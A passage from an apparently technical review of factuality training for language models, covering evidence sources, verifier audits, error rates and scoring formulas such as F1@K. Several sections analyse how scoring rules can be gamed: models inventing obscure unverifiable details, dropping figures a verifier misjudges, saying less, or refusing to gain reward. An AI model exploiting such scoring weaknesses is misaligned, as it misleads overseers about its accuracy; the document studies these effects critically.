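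The drop to .140 probably has other causes besides the smaller source. For the Wikipedia check, the retriever split the article into 25-word windows and ranked them by the words they shared with the claim, while FActScore uses passages of up to 256 tokens. A short window can contain a date without the name of the event it belongs to, so the verifier can't match it to the claim. Search results and article windows also differ in form, so the comparison changes both the source and the retrieval.

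The verdicts themselves add more error. The two researchers who labeled VeriScore's claims by hand also judged biography claims against up to ten passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. On the 142 claims where they agreed, the automatic Wikipedia verdict matched theirs 77.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .50, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones.

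Because far more claims are labeled unsupported than supported, errors at these rates would not cancel out. Of the 5 claims per biography labeled as supported by Wikipedia, about 1 would be labeled wrongly. Of the 23 labeled unsupported, about 5 would be labeled wrongly, so the corrected count of supported claims would be about 9. This is only an illustration, since error rates from the audit's balanced sample need not hold for all claims. The audit also used selected passages rather than the whole article, so it can't detect when the retriever missed a fact that the article contains.

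Another test from the same study suggests that a whole-Wikipedia index may agree with web search better than a single article does. Amatya and colleagues compared the published FactAlign model with its base model on 190 prompts that ask for long answers. On a 100-point score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, FactAlign led by 2.68 points with web search and 3.13 points with the 2021 Wikipedia index. The difference between these leads is well within the statistical uncertainty. The test compared only two models, on prompts other than the biographies, so it doesn't establish that the two sources would rank other models alike.

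### How to count what the source does not mention

Preference pairs are more sensitive to missing evidence than averages are, because two responses to the same prompt can differ in how many unverifiable claims they contain. Suppose that responses A and B each make ten claims, and that every claim not found in Wikipedia happens to be true:

| | Supported | Contradicted | True but not found | Not found counts as false | Not found left out | Share actually true |
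|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 | .70 | .78 | .80 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | .50 | .83 | .90 |

If claims that are not found count as false, A scores .70 and B scores .50, so A is preferred. If the scorer excludes those claims, A scores 7/9 (.78) and B scores 5/6 (.83), so B is preferred. B is also the more accurate response, with nine true claims to A's eight. The usual rule of counting claims that are not found as false therefore reverses this pair, even though the verifier made no mistake about the evidence.

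Leaving the claims out is a poor general rule, however. Suppose response C has five supported claims, one contradicted claim and four invented details that no page mentions. The verifier's labels for C are the same as for B, so C also scores .83 and beats A, even though only half of its claims are true. A response with one supported claim and nine such inventions would score 1.00. Training on these labels would not discourage a model from inventing details too obscure for anyone to have written about. Rewards that penalize only contradicted claims have the same weakness.

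Which rule does less harm depends on how many of the not-found claims are true. If each one counts as a fraction q of a true claim, A scores (7 + q)/10 and B scores (5 + 4q)/10, so B scores higher when q is above 2/3. A sensible value for q is the share of not-found claims that are true, so in this example B is the better choice only if that share is usually above two thirds.

Amatya and colleagues' comparison allows a rough guess at this share. Of the 23 claims per biography that Wikipedia did not support, about 7 (31%) had support on the web. The share of true claims among those that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts should be higher, because the 23 include contradicted claims and web search misses some true ones. It could still be well under two thirds. For a small model writing about people it knows little about, counting claims not found as false may be the better of the two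 rules. With a more accurate model, a larger share of the claims not found would presumably be true, so the same rule would reverse more of its pairs.

A cautious labeler could also discard pairs that the source can't settle. The share of A's claims that are true is .70 if the claim missing from the source is false and .80 if it is true. B's share could be anywhere from .50 to .90. Since the ranges overlap, either response could be more accurate, so the labeler would discard this pair. This avoids guessing, but it mostly removes prompts that the source covers poorly.

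A second source can reduce the number of open claims. A pipeline could check Wikipedia first and search the web only for claims that remain open, which would save some search fees. The saving would be small for the untuned model above if the first source were a single article, because more than 80% of the model's claims would still need a web search.

### Hospital records as a closed source

Liu and colleagues worked on the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. Other clinicians use this text when they take over a patient's care, and it should contain only what the patient's records establish. A claim that nobody can trace to the records is a fault even if it is true, so there is good reason to penalize claims that are Not Addressed.

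The verifier checks each claim only against notes about that patient, so it can't confuse one patient with another. The data come from 100 patients with 4,787 notes, and clinicians had already labeled 13,070 statements from summaries of their hospital stays. The researchers removed each final discharge summary from the evidence so that the verifier couldn't check claims against the human-written version of the text the model has to produce. As a result, the verifier may label a claim Not Addressed if the supporting fact was recorded only in that summary.

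Their method, VERI-DPO, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight summaries for each of 30 prompts per training patient. A medical language model with 8 billion parameters then labeled every claim, and each summary received a score:

U = n_S − 3·n_N − 0.5·n_A + 0.25·min(n, 12) − penalties

n_S, n_N and n_A are the numbers of claims that are Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed, and n is their total. The fourth term rewards summaries for containing up to 12 claims, and the penalties are for repetition and text about the task itself. A contradicted claim lowers the score six times as much as one that the records don't address.

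For responses A and B above, ignoring the penalties, this formula gives

U(A) = 7 − 6 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0
U(B) = 5 − 3 − 2 + 2.5 = 2.5

A still scores higher, but VERI-DPO keeps a pair only if the scores differ by at least 2, so it would discard this one. If Not Addressed claims had a weight below 1/3, B would score higher. Using an intermediate penalty therefore still requires deciding how much these claims should count. Liu and colleagues chose the weights by inspecting the pairs those weights produced on a separate set of patients.

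After further filters, 1,513 pairs remained, and the researchers trained the model on them with ordinary DPO. On 20 patients held out for testing, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the verifier that had labeled the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o, which had no part in the labeling. The smaller drop is the safer estimate because a model can learn the labeling verifier's mistakes. On the development data, only about 29% of that verifier's strongest contradiction flags were right. Two researchers who work on medical text also compared summaries without knowing which model had written them. In 100 judgments, they found the tuned model's summary more faithful 56 times and the original model's 18 times.

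Liu and colleagues then ran both models on 1,000 patients from a later dataset, without any further training. The results separate contradicted claims from missing ones:

| Judge and label | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling verifier, contradicted | 1.94% | 0.93% |
| Labeling verifier, not addressed | 4.42% | 0.85% |
| GPT-4o, contradicted | 11.17% | 10.22% |
| GPT-4o, not addressed | 7.16% | 4.82% |

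According to both judges, the share of missing claims fell by more percentage points than the share of contradicted ones, even though each missing claim carried a much smaller penalty. The tuned model made almost the same number of claims per summary (10.03 against 10.04), so it seems to have replaced some undocumented content with documented content. The penalty may not be the cause, since the supported claims that replaced missing ones could also raise a summary's score. Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty for missing claims, which would have helped separate the two effects.

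### Do the labels favor well-documented facts?

Such a shift is welcome in a hospital summary but harder to judge in a biography or a general answer, where the aim is to be accurate. Suppose two biographies of a scientist each make ten true claims. All ten claims in the first appear on her Wikipedia page. The second includes six of these and four that only a local newspaper reported. Checked against Wikipedia, the first scores 1.00 and the second .60, so training treats the second as less accurate. Across thousands of pairs, the chosen responses would tend to contain both fewer errors and more facts that are widely reported, and a model could learn to favor either feature.

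The choice of prompts also limits what the labels cover. FActScore needs an article to search, so Tian and colleagues' model received no labels for subjects without a Wikipedia page. Its behavior on those subjects carries over from better-documented ones. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply in niche fields without good reference texts. Ren and colleagues' filtering also removed questions that were vague or had several possible answers.

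Chen and colleagues had Meta's Llama 4 write about 7,000 new prompts instead of starting from a list of Wikipedia subjects. The prompts were in the style of real user questions and of questions that call for factual knowledge, and claims were checked with web search. Their DPO baseline could still exclude some subjects, because it dropped any prompt without a suitable pair of responses, and the two responses had to differ in precision by more than 0.1. If the web contains almost nothing about a subject, every response will score close to zero, and the prompt will probably be dropped.

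A preference for well-documented facts could be partly useful. Models see such facts more often in training and are more likely to state them correctly, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once. A model that learns to favor them would make fewer errors, but it might leave out true details that a reader wanted. Wikipedia-based precision can rise because a model makes fewer errors or only because it leaves out details that Wikipedia lacks, and we can't tell which from the rise alone.

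Tian and colleagues' human evaluation used the same source as their automatic scorer, Wikipedia. Evaluators received the title of the article to check each response against. They rated 58.2% of the facts in biographies as correct before factuality tuning and 84.6% after it. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just an error in the automatic scoring, but an evaluator who relies on the article can't credit a true fact that it omits.

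Ren and colleagues tested whether training against English Wikipedia carries over to questions from a Chinese test set. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 68.3% of 300 questions wrongly before training and 58.3% after. Over the same training, refusals rose from 25.7% to 35.0%, while correct answers rose only from 6.0% to 6.7%. Ren and colleagues describe the improvement as a transferable habit of checking facts, but their training method, KnowRL, rewards refusals directly. That could explain most of the improvement without any change in which facts the model tends to state.

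The comparison by Amatya and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether labels teach a model to favor the facts in their own source. FactGRPO was trained on web search verdicts, yet it was the method that gained a significant lead over the untuned model when the evidence changed to Wikipedia. If labels had that effect, FactGRPO should have had no special advantage with Wikipedia. One possible reason for its lead is that it made fewer claims, about 25 per biography compared with 28, and may have dropped minor details first. FactAlign made similar gains with web search and the Wikipedia index, so there is also no sign that its improvement depends on one source.

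A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same responses, using Wikipedia to label the pairs for one copy and web search for the other. It would then count the true claims each copy makes that have support on the web but not in Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia copy made fewer of them while both copies made equally few false claims, the labels would have taught it to avoid poorly documented facts. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Amatya and colleagues ran this test, so their studies don't isolate this effect, though the scoring rule makes it plausible.

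## How often the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a false claim, which raises the response's score, or reject a true one, which lowers it. Both mistakes make it harder to tell an accurate response from a less accurate one.

### Two error rates and their effect on a score

Let a be the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and b the share of true claims that it rejects. Suppose that a share p of a response's claims are true. The verifier accepts a share 1 − b of these and a share a of the false ones, which make up 1 − p of the total. The factual precision we should expect to measure is therefore

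q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

This is the same as q = a + (1 − a − b)p. For two responses with true precisions p₁ and p₂, subtracting one measured score from the other cancels the first a:

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability a and rejects a true claim with probability b, the average measured difference in precision between two responses is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = .10 and b = .15, a response with a true precision of .70 scores .85 × .70 + .10 × .30 = .625 on average, and a response with a true precision of .60 scores .85 × .60 + .10 × .40 = .55. The true gap of .10 shrinks to an average measured gap of .075.

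With these rates, both scores are too low, but a response with p = .20 would score .25, which is too high. The measured score is right on average only at p = a/(a + b), here .40, where the two kinds of error cancel out. If a + b = 1, as with a verifier that flips a coin, every response gets the same expected score and the labels carry no information.

Given a and b, the true precision is p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b). Correcting scores this way wouldn't make a ranking more reliable, because dividing by .75 enlarges the random error in the scores by the same factor as the true difference between them.

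The formula gives averages, so a single response with 20 claims can score well above or below q. It also assumes that a and b are the same for both responses, which is often doubtful.

Measuring a and b requires a better judge than the verifier, usually a person who reads the same evidence. In most of the studies below, the judge decides only whether that evidence supports the claim, so b would be higher if measured against the facts.

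### The 2026 audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues published the most recent audit in October 2026. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, 50 from the untuned model and 50 from each of the five tuned ones. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to general instructions, with at most one claim per response. For each claim, the annotators saw up to ten web search results and had to ignore their own knowledge. They could mark a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and numbers.

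Both annotators gave a verdict on 261 claims and agreed on 78% of them (kappa .50). On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time (kappa .65). Those 203 claims exclude every claim the annotators disagreed on, so the higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. Compared more fairly, with each annotator separately, VeriScore agreed with one on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

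VeriScore wrongly rejected claims more often than it wrongly accepted them. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These percentages imply that it accepted about 122 of the 203 claims and rejected about 81, so about 4 acceptances and 28 rejections would have been wrong. With only about 81 rejections, the 65% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

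The 97% is the share of accepted claims that are supported, while b is the share of supported claims that VeriScore rejects, so these figures don't mean that a = .03 and b = .35. To convert one to the other, we need to know what share of claims VeriScore accepts in ordinary use, and we can't get that from the audit's balanced sample.

The counts for the untuned model allow a rough conversion. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of its 27.6 claims per biography (43%) and 19.9 of its 29.4 claims per answer to a general instruction (68%). Applying the audit's percentages to both gives:

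| Share of all claims | Biographies | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, supported | .42 | .66 |
| Accepted, not supported | .01 | .02 |
| Rejected, supported | .20 | .11 |
| Rejected, not supported | .37 | .21 |
| Implied a | .03 | .09 |
| Implied b | .32 | .15 |

The same confirmed shares imply that VeriScore rejects about a third of the supported claims in biographies and about a seventh in the other answers. The measured gap would then be about 65% of the true gap in biographies and 76% in the other answers. These figures are illustrative because the audit pooled six models and both kinds of prompt, and the confirmed shares may differ between them. The conversion also leaves out disputed claims, where a verifier probably errs most.

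If the biography column is roughly right, the evidence supported about 62% of the claims in those biographies, but VeriScore accepted only 43%. Amatya and colleagues also conclude that VeriScore, if anything, underestimates precision. This matters less for ranking, because lowering all scores equally doesn't change their order.

The opposite happens when a label is rare: even a verifier with low error rates is usually wrong when it assigns that label. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a set of summaries contradict the records, and that a verifier flags 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 claims, it flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about a third of its flags are right. This may partly explain why only 29% of the strongest contradiction flags were right in Liu and colleagues' work on hospital summaries.

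### Earlier validation studies

In FActScore (Min et al., 2023), two freelance fact-checkers labeled each biography in a 10% sample. They agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. The researchers reexamined 30 PerplexityAI claims that the fact-checkers had marked as unsupported and found that three of the labels were wrong. One of the mislabeled claims, that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, was supported by the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not by his own.

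Min and colleagues then compared the human scores with those of several automatic verifiers. The best known result is an "error rate" below 2%, which is easy to misread. It is the difference between two average scores for a whole model and doesn't measure how many verdicts are wrong. The table shows the scores when the verifiers could read retrieved passages:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
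|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama verifier | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama verifier with a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT as verifier | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

The second check estimates how likely each word of the claim is, based on similar text in the knowledge source. The combined system accepts a claim only if it passes both checks. The "below 2%" figure comes from the combined system's errors on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which were 1.4 and 0.4 points. Its error on PerplexityAI was 9.9 points.

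Measured precision can be close to true precision even when many verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel in the total. Suppose a model's true precision is .715, and the verifier accepts 25% of false claims (a = .25) and rejects 10% of true ones (b = .10). The verifier then wrongly accepts .25 × .285 = .071 of all claims and wrongly rejects .10 × .715 = .072. The measured score is almost exactly right, yet 14% of the verdicts are wrong. Such canceling did occur. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the Llama verifier did, but most of its mistakes were false acceptances, so its totals could still be further off.

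The table also shows that a and b vary with the model whose text is being checked. If they were fixed, measured gaps would be smaller than true ones, but between InstructGPT and ChatGPT the human score rises by 15.8 points and the Llama verifier's by 18.8. Between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, the human score rises by 13.2 points while the verifier's falls by 3.8, so the verifier must have been more lenient with ChatGPT's text than with PerplexityAI's. Its error rates should differ less between two samples from one model, which is a reason to trust pairs drawn from one model more than comparisons between models.

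To validate SAFE in 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts on about 16,000 claims with the labels given by Min and colleagues' annotators, and found agreement on 72%. They then judged 100 of the disagreements themselves, using Google Search, and sided with SAFE in 76.

If that rate held for all disagreements, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be correct on about 93% of claims (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). The second assumption is generous, because the researchers didn't check those cases. The comparison also favored SAFE because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia, whereas SAFE and the researchers used Google. Some of the annotators' "errors" may have been correct based on Wikipedia alone. The researchers who settled the disagreements had also built SAFE.

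Before choosing a verifier for VeriScore, Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims against search results, with 50 of the claims going to all three. All three agreed on 82% of those 50 (a multi-annotator kappa of .73). This is a good result for a hard task, but a verifier trained to match one of these annotators could hardly agree with the others much more often than that annotator did.

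Of the 320 claims, 55% were judged to be supported and only 9 (2.8%) to be contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, nearly always because the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. A VeriScore-style verifier therefore rarely has to detect a contradiction. Far more often, it has to decide whether related evidence is close enough to count as support, and people also disagree about that.

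Song and colleagues tested four language models on these claims, and GPT-4o matched the annotators best. They then trained a smaller open verifier on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it will have learned GPT-4o's mistakes too.

### What verifier benchmarks measure

A benchmark for verifiers consists of statement-document pairs, each labeled for whether the document supports the statement. LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection, combines 11 such datasets. The verifier receives the document, so its score doesn't depend on how well it searches.

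*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) tested 13 verifiers on examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets, and also checked the benchmark labels. Four language models judged 1,749 examples. The researchers took the cases where a model disagreed with the official label, used another model to discard those with poor reasoning, and read the remaining 344 by hand. The official label was wrong in 117 cases, the right answer was debatable in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68.

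Wrong labels thus made up 6.7% of all examples, and debatable labels made up 9.1%. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the full datasets, because they had already filtered out many vague statements. They may also have missed wrong labels that all four models agreed with.

Correcting the labels and removing the debatable cases changed the ranking. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, out of 100:

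| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. A builder choosing a verifier by the original scores might have wrongly preferred it to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1 reached 88.7, the best result in the study. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best verifiers available now. The label problem remains for newer models, because even a perfect verifier would lose points wherever the official label is wrong.

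On the corrected set, which contained 897 supported and 693 unsupported statements, MiniCheck had an F1 of 82.6 for the supported statements and 79.9 for the unsupported ones. From these figures, we can infer that it accepted about 15% of the unsupported statements and rejected a little over 20% of the supported ones. With these error rates, a true gap of .10 would appear as about .064. The benchmark is probably harder than typical labeling work, since the researchers removed statements copied almost word for word from the document.

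Small verifiers did worst on claims that require long chains of inference. On CoverBench, a dataset with tables and other complex documents, MiniCheck scored about 60, while o1 with examples scored over 75. Most claims in a biography need only one or two sentences of evidence, so this weakness should matter less for biographies than for answers about finance or science.

In debatable cases, the verdict depends heavily on the instructions. One of Seo and colleagues' prompts used SAFE's wording, which accepts a claim if the document strongly implies it. The other, which contained the nine examples, told the model to reject a claim if any part of it was missing from the document. When the document gave incomplete information, o1 accepted 87% of statements with SAFE's wording and 60% with the stricter prompt. A builder can therefore trade false acceptances for false rejections by rewording the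 prompt, but can't tune it on these claims because they have no agreed answer.

### Veri-R1, a verifier trained to search

In labeling, the verifier depends on a search, so benchmarks that supply the document leave out much of the work. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to both search for evidence and judge claims against it. The model receives a claim, writes a plan, and sends up to three queries to a search engine over a fixed collection of text. It then answers "support", "refute" or "not enough info" and lists the passages that justify the answer.

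He and colleagues trained it with online reinforcement learning, using this reward:

R = 2·w·[label correct] + |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G| + F

The bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the set of passages the model cites, G is the set human annotators listed, and the fraction is the overlap between them. F is 1 if the output has the required format. The weight w is 1 if the model cites every passage in G, 0.5 if it cites more than half of them, and 0 if it cites fewer. For "not enough info", w is always 1, since there may be no passages to find.

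Suppose a claim has two parts, each with its own passage. A model that cites one of these passages and nothing else, and correctly answers "support", gets 0 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. If it cites both, it gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The weight is meant to discourage the model from checking half a claim and guessing the rest. When He and colleagues removed it, one model began to cite complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps.

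The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, show both the gain and what remains:

| Dataset | Correct labels before | Correct labels after | Label and evidence correct after | GPT-4o, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% | 61.2% | 28.9% | 65.0% |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7% | 61.1% | 31.7% | 54.8% |
| FEVER | 62.8% | 69.6% | 49.1% | 74.3% |
| SciFact | 54.4% | 63.4% | 38.8% | 75.0% |
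| HOVER | 62.3% | 63.7% | 53.7% | 73.6% |

The model trained only on claims from the first two datasets, and it improved most on those. Its 63.7% on HOVER is a weak result, because HOVER has two labels in equal numbers and guessing would give 50%. On the other datasets, guessing would give 33%.

The GPT-4o column suggests that searching causes more errors than reading does. He and colleagues had kept only the claims for which GPT-4o, when given sufficient evidence, chose exactly the right label and passages. When it had to find the evidence itself, it gave the wrong label for a quarter to nearly half of these claims. Some of the drop in accuracy could be chance, because a model that answers correctly once may not do so again.

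Claims that the evidence contradicts were usually the hardest to verify. On FEVEROUS, the trained Qwen model got both the label and the evidence right for 30% of supported claims but only 11% of refuted ones. The researchers think refuted claims are harder because the model has to find a passage that specifically conflicts with the claim. In a labeling pipeline, mistaking "refute" for "not enough info" would change a score like that of Liu and colleagues but not factual precision. Mistaking either label for "support" would raise both scores.

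He et al. tested Veri-R1 on benchmark claims, most of which people wrote for the benchmarks, and did not use it to label preference pairs. Its error rates on claims extracted from a language model's answers could be higher or lower.

### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same a and b can have very different effects on training. If errors are random, the verifier is equally likely to misjudge any true claim, whatever its subject or wording, and the same goes for false claims. Over thousands of pairs, such errors weaken the signal without favoring any type of answer. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the claim, so they bias the labels in a consistent direction. More data doesn't remove this bias, and a model can learn to produce the kind of claim that the verifier accepts too often.

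Seo and colleagues sorted the 68 clear mistakes in their study by type. In 47% of them, the verifier overlooked a detail of the statement, and in 37% it misread the evidence. Overgeneralization accounted for 9% and numerical errors for 7%. The 68 include only mistakes whose reasoning was good enough to pass the screening, so crude mistakes may be underrepresented.

A verifier overlooks a detail when it accepts a claim that the evidence only partly supports. One statement called Colin Kolles, co-founder of the racing team ByKolles, the "youngest son of Romulus Kolles". The document showed that he was a son of Romulus and had held the jobs listed in the statement, but not that he was the youngest. GPT-4o wrote that all parts were supported. If a verifier often makes this mistake, a model could raise its score by adding invented details to well-documented facts.

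A verifier can reject a correct claim because it gets a calculation wrong. In a table of malaria patients, 5 of 14 people in the vaccine group and all 6 in the placebo group became infected. A statement correctly gave the difference in infection rates as 0.643 (1 − 5/14), but GPT-4o counted 13 people in the vaccine group, calculated 0.615 and rejected it. Dates and amounts should be easier to check when the verifier only has to compare them with a passage. But if the verifier often fails at arithmetic, an answer that avoids calculated figures will score better than an equally accurate one that includes them.

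What the verifier learned in training can also bias its judgments. One statement to be checked was that the consonants of Araona, a Bolivian language, include the Spanish "ñ". According to Seo and colleagues, the document listed the phonetic symbol for this sound but didn't connect it with the Spanish letter. OpenAI's o3-mini made the connection from its training and accepted the statement. The connection was correct, so Seo and colleagues classed the case as debatable. Relying on training would cause errors where the learned information is false or out of date. For example, the verifier might accept that a minister still holds an office although the retrieved article reports her resignation.

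A verifier that relies on its memory over the retrieved passage is most dangerous when it has learned the same falsehoods as the model being trained. In Tian and colleagues' method, Llama-1-7B wrote the biographies, and a fine-tuned version of the same model checked them. If Llama's training text had led it to associate Yo-Yo Ma with 1951, it might write that he was born that year, and the verifier might accept the claim even when the passage gives 1955. Training would then reinforce the mistake.

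Min and colleagues' results suggest how large the problem can be without retrieved evidence. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90.1% of the claims, while human annotators found support in Wikipedia for 58.3%. It must therefore have accepted at least three quarters of the claims the annotators found unsupported, though some of those may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. With retrieved passages, it accepted 65.1% of the claims in the same biographies, much closer to the human figure. Evidence reduces the effect of a shared memory, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it eliminates that effect.

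Systematic errors can reverse a ranking even on average, which random errors with fixed rates can't do as long as a + b is below 1. Suppose that response A has a true precision of .70 and many exact figures, and response B has a precision of .60 and few figures. The verifier accepts 10% of false claims in both. It rejects 30% of A's true claims because it handles figures badly, but only 10% of B's:

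q(A) = .70 × .70 + .10 × .30 = .52
q(B) = .90 × .60 + .10 × .40 = .58

The less accurate response becomes the preferred one in the pair. If this happens on thousands of prompts, the model learns to leave out figures, and its measured precision rises because the verifier makes fewer mistakes on the remaining claims.

Scoring the same responses twice can reveal random errors but not systematic ones. A verifier that always overlooks words like "youngest" would make the same mistake both times. Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to score one model's answers to 64 prompts twice, and the two results differed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That difference includes variation in extraction and search as well as in verdicts.

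A verifier from a different model family may catch mistakes specific to the first, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the hospital study by Liu and colleagues. But two language models can also share mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar text. Checking claims by hand and reporting a and b separately for dates, calculated figures, causal statements and other types of claim would be more informative than reporting a single agreement rate. Amatya and colleagues' audit, with 300 claims spread over six models, is too small for this. A type that made up a tenth of the sample would have 30 claims, and an error rate of 20% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

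## Ranking by precision and what precision leaves out

If the extractor, retriever and verifier make no mistakes, a response's score depends only on its number of supported claims, its total number of claims, and the formula that combines them. Different formulas can rank the same two responses in opposite orders, and none of the common ones measures whether the claims answer the question.

### Four scores from two counts

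Let S be the number of supported claims in a response and T the number of all its claims. Factual precision is S/T. Smoothed precision adds one to the denominator:

S / (T + 1)

Chen and colleagues use the smoothed version to avoid dividing by zero when a response has no claims. Smoothing also lowers the scores of very short responses. A response whose only claim is supported scores .50 instead of 1.00, while a response with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores .91 and one with 50 out of 50 scores .98.

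The detail level is S, the number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues add λ·ln(1 + S) to a score, where λ is a weight and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the one before. Going from 0 to 9 supported claims adds as much as going from 9 to 99.

F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, combines precision with recall. Recall normally means the share of all relevant facts that a response includes, but nobody knows how many relevant facts there are about Yo-Yo Ma. The formula therefore treats K supported claims as a complete answer:

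P = S/T
R = min(S/K, 1)
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

A response with no supported claims scores 0. The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two.

Now take two answers to the same question, a short one with 9 supported claims out of 10 and a long one with 40 out of 50:

| Score | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | .90 | .80 |
| Smoothed precision | .82 | .78 |
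| Smoothed precision + .01·ln(1 + S) | .84 | .82 |
| Smoothed precision + .1·ln(1 + S) | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| F1@20 | .60 | .89 |

The short answer has higher precision and higher smoothed precision. Adding the detail term puts the long answer first when λ is .1 but not when it is .01 (the two answers tie when λ is about .024). F1@20 also puts the long answer first, by a wide margin. The long answer has 31 more supported claims and 9 more unsupported ones, so which answer is better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

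As long as S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Up to K supported claims, F1@K is twice the smoothed precision, with K added to the denominator instead of 1. The larger the added number, the less a doubtful claim lowers the score. The short answer has 9 of its 10 claims supported, so extra claims raise its precision only if more than 90% of them are supported. The threshold is 82% for smoothed precision and 9/30, or 30%, for F1@20. Adding ten claims, four of them supported, would lower the short answer's precision from .90 to .65 but raise its F1@20 from .60 to .65. Ranking pairs by F1@20 can therefore favor guessing until a response has 20 supported claims. After that, recall stays at 1 and only precision affects the score.

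One retraining run fits this pattern. FactAlign marks a response as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. Amatya and colleagues ran three rounds of FactAlign on Google's small Gemma-2B model. The average response shrank from 705 to 593 words, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. This is weak evidence about the formula, because the run left out part of the original training data and the model's F1@100 fell from .428 to .401.

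### Choosing K

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce in a domain, such as biographies, so a response's score depends on which other models are compared. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with the values of K that different sets of models would have given. The untuned model scored .442 with K = 5 and .331 with K = 29. The K of 5 came from a set of twelve models that included five versions of FAITH, whose one-word answers lowered the median. On general instructions, the untuned model's score fell from .684 to .574 as K rose from 7 to 24.

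The models that answered at length kept nearly the same ranking, but the conclusions about them changed. With K = 20, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untuned model on biographies once irrelevant claims were removed. Adding one more training run to the set raised the median to 23, and with K = 23 the difference was no longer significant.

A preference pair uses the same K for both responses, so a shift that affects both scores equally doesn't change their order. K can still decide which response ranks higher. In the worked comparison, the short answer has the higher F1@K if K is 10 or less, and the long answer does if K is 11 or more. Chen and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. They object that a median taken from model responses doesn't show how much a complete answer should contain. A single K for a whole domain also gives a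 question that needs three facts the same target as one that needs thirty.

### Saying less

A model can raise its precision by dropping its least certain claims. Suppose it makes ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true and ten that are each 50% likely to be true, for an expected precision of .70. Dropping the second ten raises this to .90 and removes about five true claims and five false ones. Many readers would accept that trade. But a biography containing only one claim, 99% likely to be true, would have even higher expected precision, and few readers would want it.

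Chen and colleagues tested selecting training responses by precision. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each prompt, with reasoning before the answer, and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Across six sets of test prompts, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The new reasoning format may have contributed to the loss of detail, so we can't attribute all of it to the selection rule.

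Amatya and colleagues found the most extreme case in FAITH, whose biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untuned model. Despite its high precision, FAITH's F1@20 was only about .04, against .37 for the untuned model. They attribute the short answers mainly to FAITH's training data, which consists of brief answers to factual questions. FAITH therefore shows that a model can have high precision while saying very little, but it isn't evidence that ranking by precision produces one-word answers.

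### Declining to answer

Refusals can also raise a score that counts only attempted answers. KnowRL gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for refusing. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below 2/3. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore earns more by refusing.

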